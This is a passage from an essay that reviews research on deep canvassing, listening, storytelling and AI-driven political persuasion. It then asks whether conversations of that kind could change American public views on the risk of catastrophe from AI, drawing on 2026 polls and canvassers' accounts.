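In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) name the three kinds of story that Tom's visit touched on. If Tom had gone on to describe what the man at work had been through, that would have been *vicarious perspective-giving*, in which people tell the story of someone they know from the group in question. The story of the landlady with the soup is *analogic perspective-taking*. Hearing about Luis is *perspective-getting*, which means hearing about another person's experience from that person or from someone who tells their story.

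Earlier trials had mostly combined listening, stories and arguments. The 2023 paper reports three field studies and a survey experiment that varied them separately. Leaving out the prompts for the voter's own stories, both vicarious and analogic, did not weaken the effect. Conversations in which people only heard about someone else's experience, called perspective-getting, still reduced prejudice durably. The survey experiment had similar results and suggested that perspective-getting works through more than one psychological mechanism.

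The people who developed the method put the voter's own story at the centre of it, so this result is awkward for them. On the 2023 evidence, Elena could have skipped the landlady, told Tom about Luis and done about as well. The immigration teams had picked the compassion question by impression, which a voter's tears on the doorstep can strongly influence. I wouldn't drop the question on this evidence alone, because the effects are so small that a modest loss from dropping it would be hard to see. But a new programme short of time should work on its canvassers' own stories first.

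The storyteller doesn't have to belong to the group being discussed. In the 2018 trial, Kalla and Broockman found that the full conversation had an effect of 0.12 when the canvasser was an immigrant and 0.08 when the canvasser was not, a difference that was not significant. The storyteller doesn't have to be present either. For *Personal Narratives Reduce Negative Attitudes toward Refugees and Immigrant Outgroups*, Audette, Horowitz and Michelitch (2020) worked with Somalis in Kenya to record two personal narratives, one about the hardships refugees face and the other about the opposition to terrorism that Muslims and Christians share. They found that hearing such narratives improved attitudes. Nobody listens to the participant when a recording is played, so this is some evidence, from another team on another continent, that a story can work by itself.

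Stories are less reliable at changing minds when the subject is a disputed decision that doesn't centre on a group of people. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which people respected and trusted someone more if their story focused on lived experience rather than opinions, but did not change their own stance. When the researchers tried the stories out in practice, some participants with strong views used them to reinforce what they already thought.

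More encouraging evidence comes from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. *ARGUS* (2026) found that arguments there persuaded more often the more they resembled stories. A one-point rise in a score for suspense, curiosity and surprise was associated with 80% higher odds of success. But users chose for themselves whether to tell stories, so the link may simply reflect good writers being better at both storytelling and arguing. Earlier studies of similar material also found weaker links.

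### Listening on trial

In Kalla and Broockman's theory, listening was equally important in changing minds. They and two colleagues tested this in *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025). They arranged video calls of about ten minutes between trained professional canvassers and 1,485 people in the United States, again about unauthorized immigration.

The researchers made two random choices for each call. One decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and the other whether the canvasser practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening while the participant gave their opinions. That makes four kinds of call: story and listening, story only, listening only, and neither. With all four, one can subtract:

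what listening adds to a story = effect of the story with good listening − effect of the story without it

The 2018 trial had nothing to put in the last term, because no canvasser in it told stories without listening well.

Hearing the story made people less prejudiced and more favourable on policy. The researchers describe the change as meaningful and durable, since it was still there in a survey five weeks later. Good listening by the canvasser did not detectably increase the story's effect.

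Participants thought better of canvassers who listened and gave more thought to what they heard, which suggests that the canvassers listened well and that participants noticed. Listening is supposed to persuade partly through these two effects, but here it produced both without persuading people any more. I think this damages the theory more than if listening had had no effect at all. The result is also more credible because two of the researchers had argued the opposite in print a few years earlier.

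Being heard may not help because people who are invited to explain their opinion also rehearse it. Psychologists have often found that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly, and "What puts you at a 4?" asks for such a justification. This effect could cancel out any softening that comes from being listened to, though the trial did not establish that this happened.

Listening could still matter in other ways. These participants were already on a video call, whereas canvassers at a door have to keep a stranger there. In the 2018 trial, about 30% of the people they reached for the full conversation did not finish it. If listening keeps more people in the conversation, more of them would hear the story, even if listening doesn't make the story more persuasive. The result also doesn't show that scolding is harmless, because leaving out good listening is milder than showing contempt.

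Someone who talks to a brother or a colleague about a difficult subject will probably do so again, and a better opinion of the persuader could help in the third or fourth conversation. A single call between strangers can't test that, and the closest evidence gives it only weak support. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, found across several studies that good listening made speakers more open to their political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. The effect on speakers' willingness to talk again was inconsistent across studies, but it was positive (0.20) and statistically significant when the studies were pooled.

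Some evidence favours listening. *Listening to understand* reports four experiments, one with a video scene and three with live conversations, that compared poor, moderate and high-quality listening during disagreements. Speakers with a good listener felt more connected to that person, reflected on their own view less defensively and ended up with less extreme attitudes.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a person who goes from 9 to 7 on a ten-point scale has become less extreme but still disagrees with you. The poor listeners may also explain some of the gap, since talking to somebody who is plainly not paying attention could make anyone hold their views more firmly. Canvassers have some reason to listen well if they want people to hold their views a little less firmly, but they need something else as well to get people to change sides.

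### Persuasion by question

The idea of self-persuasion suggests a version of the method in which the persuader only asks good questions and offers no story or argument. Counsellors use such a method, called *motivational interviewing*, to draw out a client's own mixed feelings and reasons for change. It has a good record in treating mental illness.

In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model much weaker than today's, try to move people away from their initial positions on two political issues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). The study on immigration had 1,862 participants, and the one on how schools handle controversial topics had 1,819. Some participants read a single persuasive message, either generic or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or conducted a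 motivational interview.

The messages and the direct argument all worked about equally well. The reported effects range from about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The researchers had predicted that the interview would work best and the generic message worst. In the interview, the model supplied no new information and used only what participants brought up themselves.

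That may be the explanation. Someone who sees a counsellor about drinking usually half wants to stop, and a skilled question can bring that out. A person who wants less immigration may have no such wish to change, and a few typed questions won't create one. The interviews were also short, at six turns. Still, these studies come closest to testing self-persuasion on its own, and it did not do well.

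Asking people to explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects once looked more promising. In 2013, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman reported that people became more moderate after trying to do this. The idea was that people notice how little they understand as they try to explain. Someone sure about a carbon tax, for example, might lose some confidence after trying to say how it would lower emissions. The finding is attractive because it would let a persuader change minds just by asking questions out of honest curiosity.

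Only the first half of the idea held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. After explaining a policy, people did say they understood it less well than they had thought, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. The same replications confirmed that people who justify a belief hold it more strongly afterwards, which is the risk in asking someone like Tom for his reasons.

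So a question can make people notice that they know less than they thought, but they may still see no reason to change their minds. Asking questions without offering a view of one's own has a poor record of persuading people, though questions may still help to find out what someone thinks or lead into a story.

### Letting an AI make the case

AI systems can follow a script thousands of times, which makes them useful for comparing one approach with another. Experiments with them have also produced the strongest evidence that facts can persuade people.

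The results of the study closest to the original method agree with those of the field trials. Costello and colleagues had a language model hold deep canvassing conversations about undocumented immigrants. The immediate effect on support for policy (d = 0.14) was about as large as the effect on prejudice. Five weeks later, during the 2024 American election, the treated group was still less prejudiced, by 2.56 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

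They also searched the transcripts for patterns that correlated with the change. The best predictor was a sequence in which the model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the model told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of plain information did not predict change. This is only a correlation, and people who readily admit to knowing no immigrants may have been easier to persuade anyway. But the sequence looks a lot like perspective-getting, and the finding comes from a largely different group of researchers.

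The findings are different for politics in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random for each conversation. The plainest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, use deep canvassing, or concentrate on facts and evidence.

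Models told to use facts were the most persuasive. They moved people by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to persuade, and the next-best strategy was clearly behind. Models told to use deep canvassing did significantly worse than those simply told to persuade.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. That figure is based on only eight strategies, and the correlation is very uncertain (0.76, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99). The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

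A year later, some of the same researchers compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in the job. All the conversations in the study were typed, and they covered ten British policy proposals.

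The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved them by 5.9 points more. In a further experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for that charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person. The AI system, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, increased them by 21.3 pence.

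The humans could use whatever approach they liked. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would give, because people chose their own approach, and fundraisers are not trained deep canvassers. But if stories and listening had a large general advantage, we would expect to see some sign of it here.

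To find out where the AI's advantage came from, the researchers limited its replies to about the length and speed of a debater's messages. Normally it wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly. With the limits, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat it. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell by nearly twice as much as their sense of being understood.

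The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a reported increase of 54%, which brought the total to between four and five. Yet these debaters tied with an AI that made 12. Perhaps they chose better claims, but accuracy does not seem to have made a claim more effective, because accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of mind.

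### Why arguments fail at the door and work in a chat

Five minutes of facts and reasons had no detectable effect on voters in Tennessee and California, while a few minutes of them on a screen moved people by several points. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments differ in so many ways.

| Experiment | Subject | Setting | First measurement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
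| Kalla and Broockman, shortened conversation | Unauthorized immigrants | A stranger at the door | From four days later | d = 0.02, not detectable |
| Argyle and colleagues, direct argument | Immigration; school teaching | Paid online study, AI | Same session | Roughly 2.5–4 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), facts and evidence | 707 British political issues | Paid online study, AI | Same session | 10.6 points |
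| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), professional canvassers | Ten British policies | Paid online study, typed by a human | Same session | 6.9 points, by any approach |

Timing is probably the biggest reason the results differ. The online studies asked for people's opinions minutes after the conversation, while the door-to-door trial waited at least four days. If Elena's facts had changed Tom's mind only for an afternoon, the trial would not have detected it. In the 2025 experiments, only about 36–42% of the change remained one month after people talked to one of the models.

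In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months for both canvassers and AI.

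How does 1.9 points compare with a deep canvass? If the standard deviation of people's answers was about 25 points, which is only a guess, it is a d of about 0.08, the same as the full immigration conversation. So a barrage of facts from an AI may leave behind about as much as ten minutes of stories at the door. It just starts from a much higher peak. (Nobody measured the immigration canvass on the day, so it may have had a peak too.)

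People's familiarity with the subject also matters, though less than one might think. New facts have more effect when people know little, and a British survey participant may never have thought about a particular policy proposal. But Argyle and colleagues tested direct arguments on immigration, a familiar subject, and they still worked, at least for the length of the survey.

An AI also presents more facts, getting through dozens of claims in the five minutes a canvasser needs for a handful. Nobody has tested whether the figure of 0.3 points per claim applies on doorsteps. If it does, five claims would shift opinion by about 1.5 points before any fading, and a trial that first measured opinion days later could easily miss that.

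People who take part in a paid study also have a reason to stay and read, while a voter can shut the door. But closed doors explain little of why the shortened conversation had such a small effect. When Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect on people who actually entered the conversation, they got 0.03 instead of 0.02.

The remaining possibility is that the medium matters. A stranger's spoken claim on the doorstep invites an immediate reply, and a voter who replies then has a position to defend. Someone reading 300 words on a screen can't interrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages left people less opportunity to argue back. They also point out that opinions formed with so little scrutiny usually fade faster, but the AI's effects did not fade faster than the humans'. None of these experiments compared the same arguments in speech and in text, so the role of the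 medium remains a guess.

There is also a simpler reason why deep canvassing did badly in the 2025 comparison. It was developed for questions about a group of people, where the canvasser can tell the voter about somebody like Luis. Many of the 707 political issues probably had no such person. If the question is how high a tax should be, or how likely something is to happen, it is much less clear whose story to tell.

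## Whether the method suits beliefs about AI catastrophe

Activists developed deep canvassing for people who disagreed with them, whereas a canvasser knocking on doors about AI would mostly meet people who already agree. In September 2026, after leading figures in the industry warned publicly that AI could end humanity, nearly three-quarters of Americans told pollsters that the possibility concerned them. But few voters had ranked AI among their most important issues earlier in the year, and some see nothing they could do about it. Deep canvassing could plausibly strengthen such people's support for controls on AI, though it is much less likely to change how probable they think a catastrophe is.

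### What Americans think now

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not.

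Even more people want the government to act. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 of the 2,140 adults polled in late September said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

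Support for pausing AI development falls when people have to give up possible benefits. Public First asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Only 48% chose the pause, and 31% wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

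Much of this worry predates the September warnings. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. That looks lower than the September figures, but "likely" is a stronger word than "moderate risk". Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier. The share who expected AI to do them more harm than good in their daily lives, 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll, had hardly changed since March.

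Liberals and conservatives have moved apart, however. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals and was almost unchanged at 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Public First poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

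### What the successful trials had in common

The trials about immigrants and transgender people had several advantages. Many voters held a settled view tied to how they saw themselves. Canvassers could tell a person's story, and voters had often been through something comparable. Voters also held a value, such as compassion, that led towards the canvasser's conclusion once they remembered it. The disagreement was about attitudes more than facts. AI risk shares some of these advantages, but only in part.

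In theory, deep canvassing works by making it safe for people to give up a view that supports their self-image. The best evidence that views on AI do this comes from a survey in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. News about AI seems unlikely to explain why the parties swapped places, so many people were probably following their own side. Trump has dismissed the warnings of extinction, so a loyal supporter who takes them seriously has to disagree with him. Others may pride themselves on not falling for hype. In the Public First poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings are trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

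But an opinion that can reverse in under two years is hardly settled. Majorities in both parties also still want strict regulation of AI, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favor in the Rutgers survey. Entrenched resistance is probably limited to a minority of the quarter who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned, since some of them may never have thought about the subject. If AI keeps dividing the parties, a method designed for entrenched views will become more useful.

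A more serious problem is that nobody has been the victim of an AI catastrophe, so canvassers have no victim's story to tell. Stories about the people concerned accounted for much of the method's effect in the trials. Canvassers could talk about harm that AI is already doing, but the story of someone who lost a job to AI gives voters a reason to worry about jobs rather than extinction.

Canvassers do have one true story to tell, which is how they came to worry about AI. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) describes how Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs, reacted to the September warnings. She saw them on her phone a block from her four-year-old's school, just after hugging the child goodbye. Kinder knew the subject professionally, but said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". In canvassing about immigration, canvassers who were not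 immigrants did best when they described their own reactions.

The nearest evidence on how a doubter would receive a story like Kinder's comes from *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021), which reports 15 studies of what makes people respect a political opponent. In one, 255 people rated opponents whose views on guns came from different sources. Opponents who had been through something harmful, such as defending their family from an intruder, got an average respect rating of 5.34. Those with a relevant but harmless experience, such as a firearm safety course, got 4.55, and those who relied on facts got 3.95. Kinder's morning resembles the safety course, because it involved AI but didn't harm her. On this evidence, her story should earn more respect than a list of statistics.

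Another of their studies, with 408 participants, is less encouraging. Respect averaged 5.08 for opponents who had suffered harm themselves, 4.66 for those whose friend or relative had, and 4.21 for those who had only read about someone. Kinder, like everyone else, had only read about an AI catastrophe. These studies also measured respect, and people can respect a worried mother without coming to share her opinion.

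It is also hard to find a comparable experience in the listener's own life. Suppose Elena went back to Tom to talk about AI and asked about a time he took a precaution that others thought excessive. He might say he fenced off the pond when his daughter was two. The neighbours found the fence ugly, and no child ever fell in, but he has never regretted it. That memory is a good reason to take precautions against a danger that seems real. But Tom knew that toddlers drown in ponds, and his experience with the fence is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

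A memory too loosely linked to AI risk may not help at all. In a study by Kubin and colleagues, an opponent whose view on guns came from an unrelated misfortune, the bankruptcy of a business, earned no more respect than one who cited facts (4.29 and 4.40). An opponent with a relevant experience scored 5.19. The study tested the speaker's experience, so the result may not apply to a listener's. A canvass on AI may still be worth trying, because the field trials suggest that the voter's own story is optional.

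Shared values look more promising. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues ran three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages matched to each person's top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about the climate. A canvasser can ask people what they value instead of guessing, as a leaflet writer must. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a preregistered field experiment on abortion by Kalla, Levine and Broockman, starts from the problem that organisations can't easily predict which moral values matter to which citizens.

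However, caring about people doesn't settle what to do about AI. Compassion for Luis leads fairly directly to letting him stay. A mother who wants her children to live may want to slow AI down, or she may want to speed it up because it could cure the disease that one of them has. In simplified form, a precaution is worth taking when:

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × harm done by a catastrophe > cost of the precaution

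Talking about children makes the harm more vivid, but it doesn't help two parents who disagree about how much a pause in AI development would change the probability of catastrophe. Elena may think a pause would lower it by five percentage points, while Tom thinks it would make no difference. Tom may even think an American pause would increase the danger by letting China get ahead, which is one of Trump's reasons for opposing a slowdown. In that case, Tom's love for his children gives him a reason to oppose the pause.

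The dispute can be about attitudes or facts, depending on whom the canvasser is talking to. In the Public First poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw that much risk but did not choose a pause. With them, a canvasser can discuss how much danger is acceptable, and for whose benefit, without having to explain how AI works. The method is less suited to someone who doubts that AI could ever escape human control, because compassion and childhood memories are not evidence about what machines will be able to do.

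### Deep canvassing on mail voting, climate and abortion

The closest thing to a test on a disputed fact is an experiment on voting by mail during the 2022 midterm elections. The Deep Canvass Institute worked with Broockman, Kalla and campaign groups in Missouri, Idaho and Georgia to counter the false claim that fraud is widespread in mail voting. Johnson's *‘Change Is Possible’* reports a survey taken ten days after the conversations. Agreement that all Americans should be allowed to vote by mail rose by 4.2 percentage points, but belief that mail voting contributes to fraud fell by only 1.9 points.

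The policy effect was more than twice as large as the effect on the factual belief. Some people apparently became more willing to allow mail voting without changing their minds about fraud. Johnson gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, so the smaller effect may be noise. These results probably also overstate how well the method would work for AI, because people can check claims about mail voting against records and court cases, whereas a canvasser who talks about AI catastrophe is asking them to accept a forecast.

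Climate change is a closer match in other ways, because the worst harm lies in the future and ordinary people can do little about it alone. Neighbours United, a community group in British Columbia, ran the best-known climate programme, in the smelting town of Trail. The group, then called the West Kootenay EcoSociety, first spent eighteen months on its script. According to Clean50's *Changing the Energy Conversation*, the script went through 58 versions in more than 800 conversations. A version passed if it consistently made at least one in three people more supportive of government climate action and a transition to renewable energy.

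That is a weak test, because each version had only about 14 conversations if they were spread evenly. In about a quarter of batches that size, a script that moves one person in four would move at least one in three by luck. With 58 versions to choose from, a group could easily pick one whose result was due to luck. The immigration teams took a similar risk with their 25 versions, but then tested the winner in a randomized trial.

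Reports of the results in Trail differ slightly. In The Nelson Daily's *Neighbours United Takes a Lead in Community Organizing*, a member of the group said the conversations had moved "over one in three people", while Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* puts the figure at over 40% of citizens. Both figures count people whose number went up, and they appear to come from the campaign itself. They don't show how many residents would have given a higher number anyway, or how many raised it to please a friendly neighbour. On 25 April 2022, the city council voted unanimously to move to 100% renewable energy by 2050. The Energy Mix's *Heavy Industry Town in B.C. Embraces 100% Renewable Energy Transition* (2022) links this vote to the canvass. The canvass may well have helped, but one vote in one town isn't enough to show that it did.

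The people Neighbours United set out to reach on climate change are a lot like the American public on AI. NDC Partnership's *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* reports that over half of the people outside British Columbia's cities agreed that climate change was a real problem but were not yet informed or engaged, so campaigners couldn't rely on their support. The 10- to 25-minute conversations were meant to make that support reliable. A canvass on AI could have the same aim.

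But climate canvassers have stories that AI canvassers lack. Montana Burgess, the director of Neighbours United, begins with her six-year-old daughter, whose severe asthma she attributes to smoke from each summer's wildfires. "Get out of fact land, and get into story-sharing land," she told activists at a session described by Sierra Club Canada. Burgess can rely on stories because her listeners have seen the smoke. Many people who hear about AI catastrophe have no comparable images of it except from films.

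Other claims for the method rest on ratings that canvassers collected themselves, or on their impressions. In late 2021, the staff of Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic member of Congress, asked people in her district to rate their support for cancelling student debt from one to ten. Johnson reports that they moved people up by two points on average. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about three points, which is only a guess, that would be an effect size (d) of about 0.67, roughly eight times that of the immigration conversations in a randomized trial. People were probably being generous to the canvasser when asked for a second rating, since it is unlikely that minds are eight times easier to change on student debt. In Kentucky, a climate group that had spoken with hundreds of people wrote only that it had seen the method change minds.

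Organisers are hopeful about using the method on abortion, but the experimental evidence is less encouraging. Caroline Duble, the political director of Avow Texas, an abortion rights group, said that people are far more supportive when asked about actual experiences of abortion than when they have to choose between "pro-choice" and "pro-life". This may be true, but the two questions are different, so a more favourable answer needn't mean that anyone has changed their mind. The doorstep experiment on abortion mentioned earlier failed to persuade people, and the effect in the randomized trial on jail policy held up poorly. The controlled evidence on topics other than prejudice is therefore mixed, and the most impressive figures come from campaigns without a control group.

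### What a conversation could change

Someone who "takes AI risk more seriously" after a conversation may think a catastrophe is more probable, worry about it more, support a policy more strongly, or be more willing to act. Each of these can change without the others. For example, a person can raise their estimate of the probability from 1% to 10% without worrying more, or start losing sleep over the danger while their estimate stays at 1%.

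Pollsters often fail to separate how bad people think AI catastrophe would be from how likely they think it is. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that asking how concerned people are about AI ending the human race is ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but very unlikely could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not at all concerned". A canvasser who asks only for a number from 0 to 10 will have the same problem, and won't know what has changed if the number goes up.

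Probability is the hardest of the four to address with this method. Tom learns something about how people without legal status live when Elena talks about Luis, but he mostly learns about Elena when she talks about how she came to fear AI. Her worry is some evidence if she knows the subject well, but volunteers usually have no special knowledge. To change his estimate for a good reason, Tom would need to hear what AI systems can do, why researchers expect trouble controlling more capable ones, and how critics respond. The deep canvassing script saves this kind of explanation for the last few minutes. It is also unclear whose explanation he would trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although about half of those in the Public First poll thought that people who warn of extinction are sincere.

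Worry should be easier to change, because a vivid personal story can make a remote danger feel near, as Kinder's reaction suggests. The argument against targeting worry is that 73% of Americans are already worried, and raising that share to 75% would achieve little on its own. A canvasser who frightens someone may also have no other effect on them.

Support for a policy is the most plausible target, because it shifted in the immigration trial and shifted more than the factual belief did in the experiment on mail voting. But the choice of policy matters a great deal. Since 86% already favour independent safety standards and 9% oppose them, canvassers would find few people to persuade. A pause leaves more room, since 31% want to continue and another 21% chose neither option. Canvassing could also strengthen support that people already express, as the immigration conversations seem to have done.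 Firm support may matter even more on AI, because agreeing with a pollster is easy and the drawbacks of a slowdown would come later.

Deep canvassing may also make people more willing to act, but the evidence is poor. Johnson reports that People's Action, a network of community organisations, estimated that its deep canvassing by phone in 2020 had a 3.1% impact on Trump's vote margin, but this is the network's estimate of its own success. The experience in British Columbia is more instructive. MECCE's *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* counts 1,842 conversations in the towns of Trail and Cranbrook, of which 1,209 were complete. Neighbours United wanted to learn from this work how to help people it had canvassed take a further step, which suggests it did not expect agreement to lead to action by itself. Concern about AI also coexists with regular use in Britain, where about half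 of the public uses it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, although using a chatbot is consistent with fearing what its successors might do.

### What stands in the way

Deep canvassing is a method for reducing people's resistance to an idea. Polls suggest that most people who do nothing about AI risk have reasons other than resistance, so the method may not suit them well.

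Some people may know too little about AI risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Some of the 52% may have considered the danger from AI itself and judged it smaller, which is a reasonable position. Others may never have heard why researchers think a system could act against its builders' wishes. The Rutgers survey found that people's actual knowledge of AI did not match their estimate of it. People who haven't heard the argument need a clear explanation and a chance to ask questions, and a conversation mostly about feelings would waste their time.

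Low priority looks like a bigger obstacle. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two. The poll was taken before the September warnings, which may have changed some minds. But at the end of October, voters' top priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

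Jain argues that the danger from AI stays theoretical for people as long as they don't see its effects in their own lives. A ten-minute conversation about what a voter hopes for their children, and what AI could do to those hopes, might make it less theoretical for a while. But the next morning the voter will face grocery bills and the war again, and no canvasser will be there to bring up AI.

People may also rank AI low because they think nothing can be done about it, which a poll about priorities can't distinguish from indifference. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI. They also quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know."

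Theusch has not dismissed the danger, and a canvasser who spent ten minutes making it more vivid would probably just make him feel worse. He would need to hear about something a truck driver in rural Minnesota could do, and be given some reason to believe it would make a difference. The opening of a deep canvass is still useful with someone like him, because asking for his view and then asking why is a quick way to find out that he feels powerless, but the canvasser needs a different script after that.

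## What conversations about AI risk have shown so far

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of deep canvassing on AI risk. The direct evidence consists of campaigners' accounts, a few studies that asked people for their views before and after a discussion, and reports from people who say a conversation changed their minds. Newcomers often seem to become more worried after an hour or less, while well-informed doubters barely changed their estimates after eight weeks. None of this work had a control group, so it can't show how much of any change came from the conversation.

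### Talking to strangers

In spring 2026, a volunteer in New York canvassed for Alex Bores, a Democratic primary candidate for Congress whose platform included AI safety. The volunteer had done about 160 hours of persuasive canvassing since 2020 and worked about five shifts for Bores in a month, telling voters that people could lose control of AI. By the volunteer's count, about 90% of voters stayed for the whole talk, and four to eight conversations an hour were persuasive. In the volunteer's experience, voters had not responded as well to any other issue.

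A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or left a name and zip code, and the volunteer guessed that the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. Taking a leaflet is easy, and nobody checked the guesses. The 90% is also less impressive because the volunteer mostly talked to people who had already stopped to read a campaign flyer. In the immigration trial, canvassers knocked on strangers' doors, and about 70% of the people they reached finished the conversation.

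The volunteer's approach was also nearly the opposite of deep canvassing. Canvassers usually start from what the voter cares about, but the volunteer raised a subject of their own, in their own terms, and these voters were willing to discuss it. The account is some evidence that college-educated New Yorkers will talk about AI, but it doesn't test whether listening and sharing stories would change their minds. Other volunteers with the same motive had similar numbers, though the author knew of none who spoke explicitly about existential risk.

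The same year, an activist travelled from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train, interviewing people along the way. *Recap of bike trip street interviews across America* reports that hardly anyone knew what the latest AI systems could do, but almost everyone was worried or became worried after thinking about it briefly. The activist often took people through the argument in steps. Most already believed that AI was nearly or about as clever as a person, and readily accepted that it would be far cleverer within 10 to 20 years. When the activist asked what would happen then, they typically said it would be pretty scary.

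Much of the persuasion comes from that sequence of questions. Someone who has just agreed that machines will soon be far cleverer than people can hardly answer that nothing much will happen. The interviewer also argued with some people, only listened to others, and reported the results from memory and impression. One reader thought such observations were more informative than yes-or-no polls, while another wondered whether anyone had checked that this kind of outreach achieves anything. Nobody contacted the interviewees again, so we don't know whether their worry lasted.

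The most useful observation is that many people seemed more upset by the prospect of being unneeded than by extinction. When the interviewer asked whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone, people said it sounded possible but didn't seem very moved. They reacted much more strongly when they imagined a world in which machines did all the work, everyone was well provided for, and nobody needed them. Plenty of people have felt unneeded after losing a job or retiring. Such a memory could open a conversation about AI, though it would lead towards the meaning of work and away from the risk of extinction.

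### Agreement that may be only verbal

Some readers of the New York volunteer's account doubted that the voters had agreed to what the volunteer thought they had. One argued that most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, which ordinary people can't control, and that most voters would understand "losing control of AI" in that sense. The reader compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are concerned that other people believe in them.

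If Elena tells Tom that we could lose control of AI, and Tom says "we already have", he may be thinking of an insurer that uses software to deny claims. Elena could wrongly believe that she had persuaded him of a risk he has never considered.

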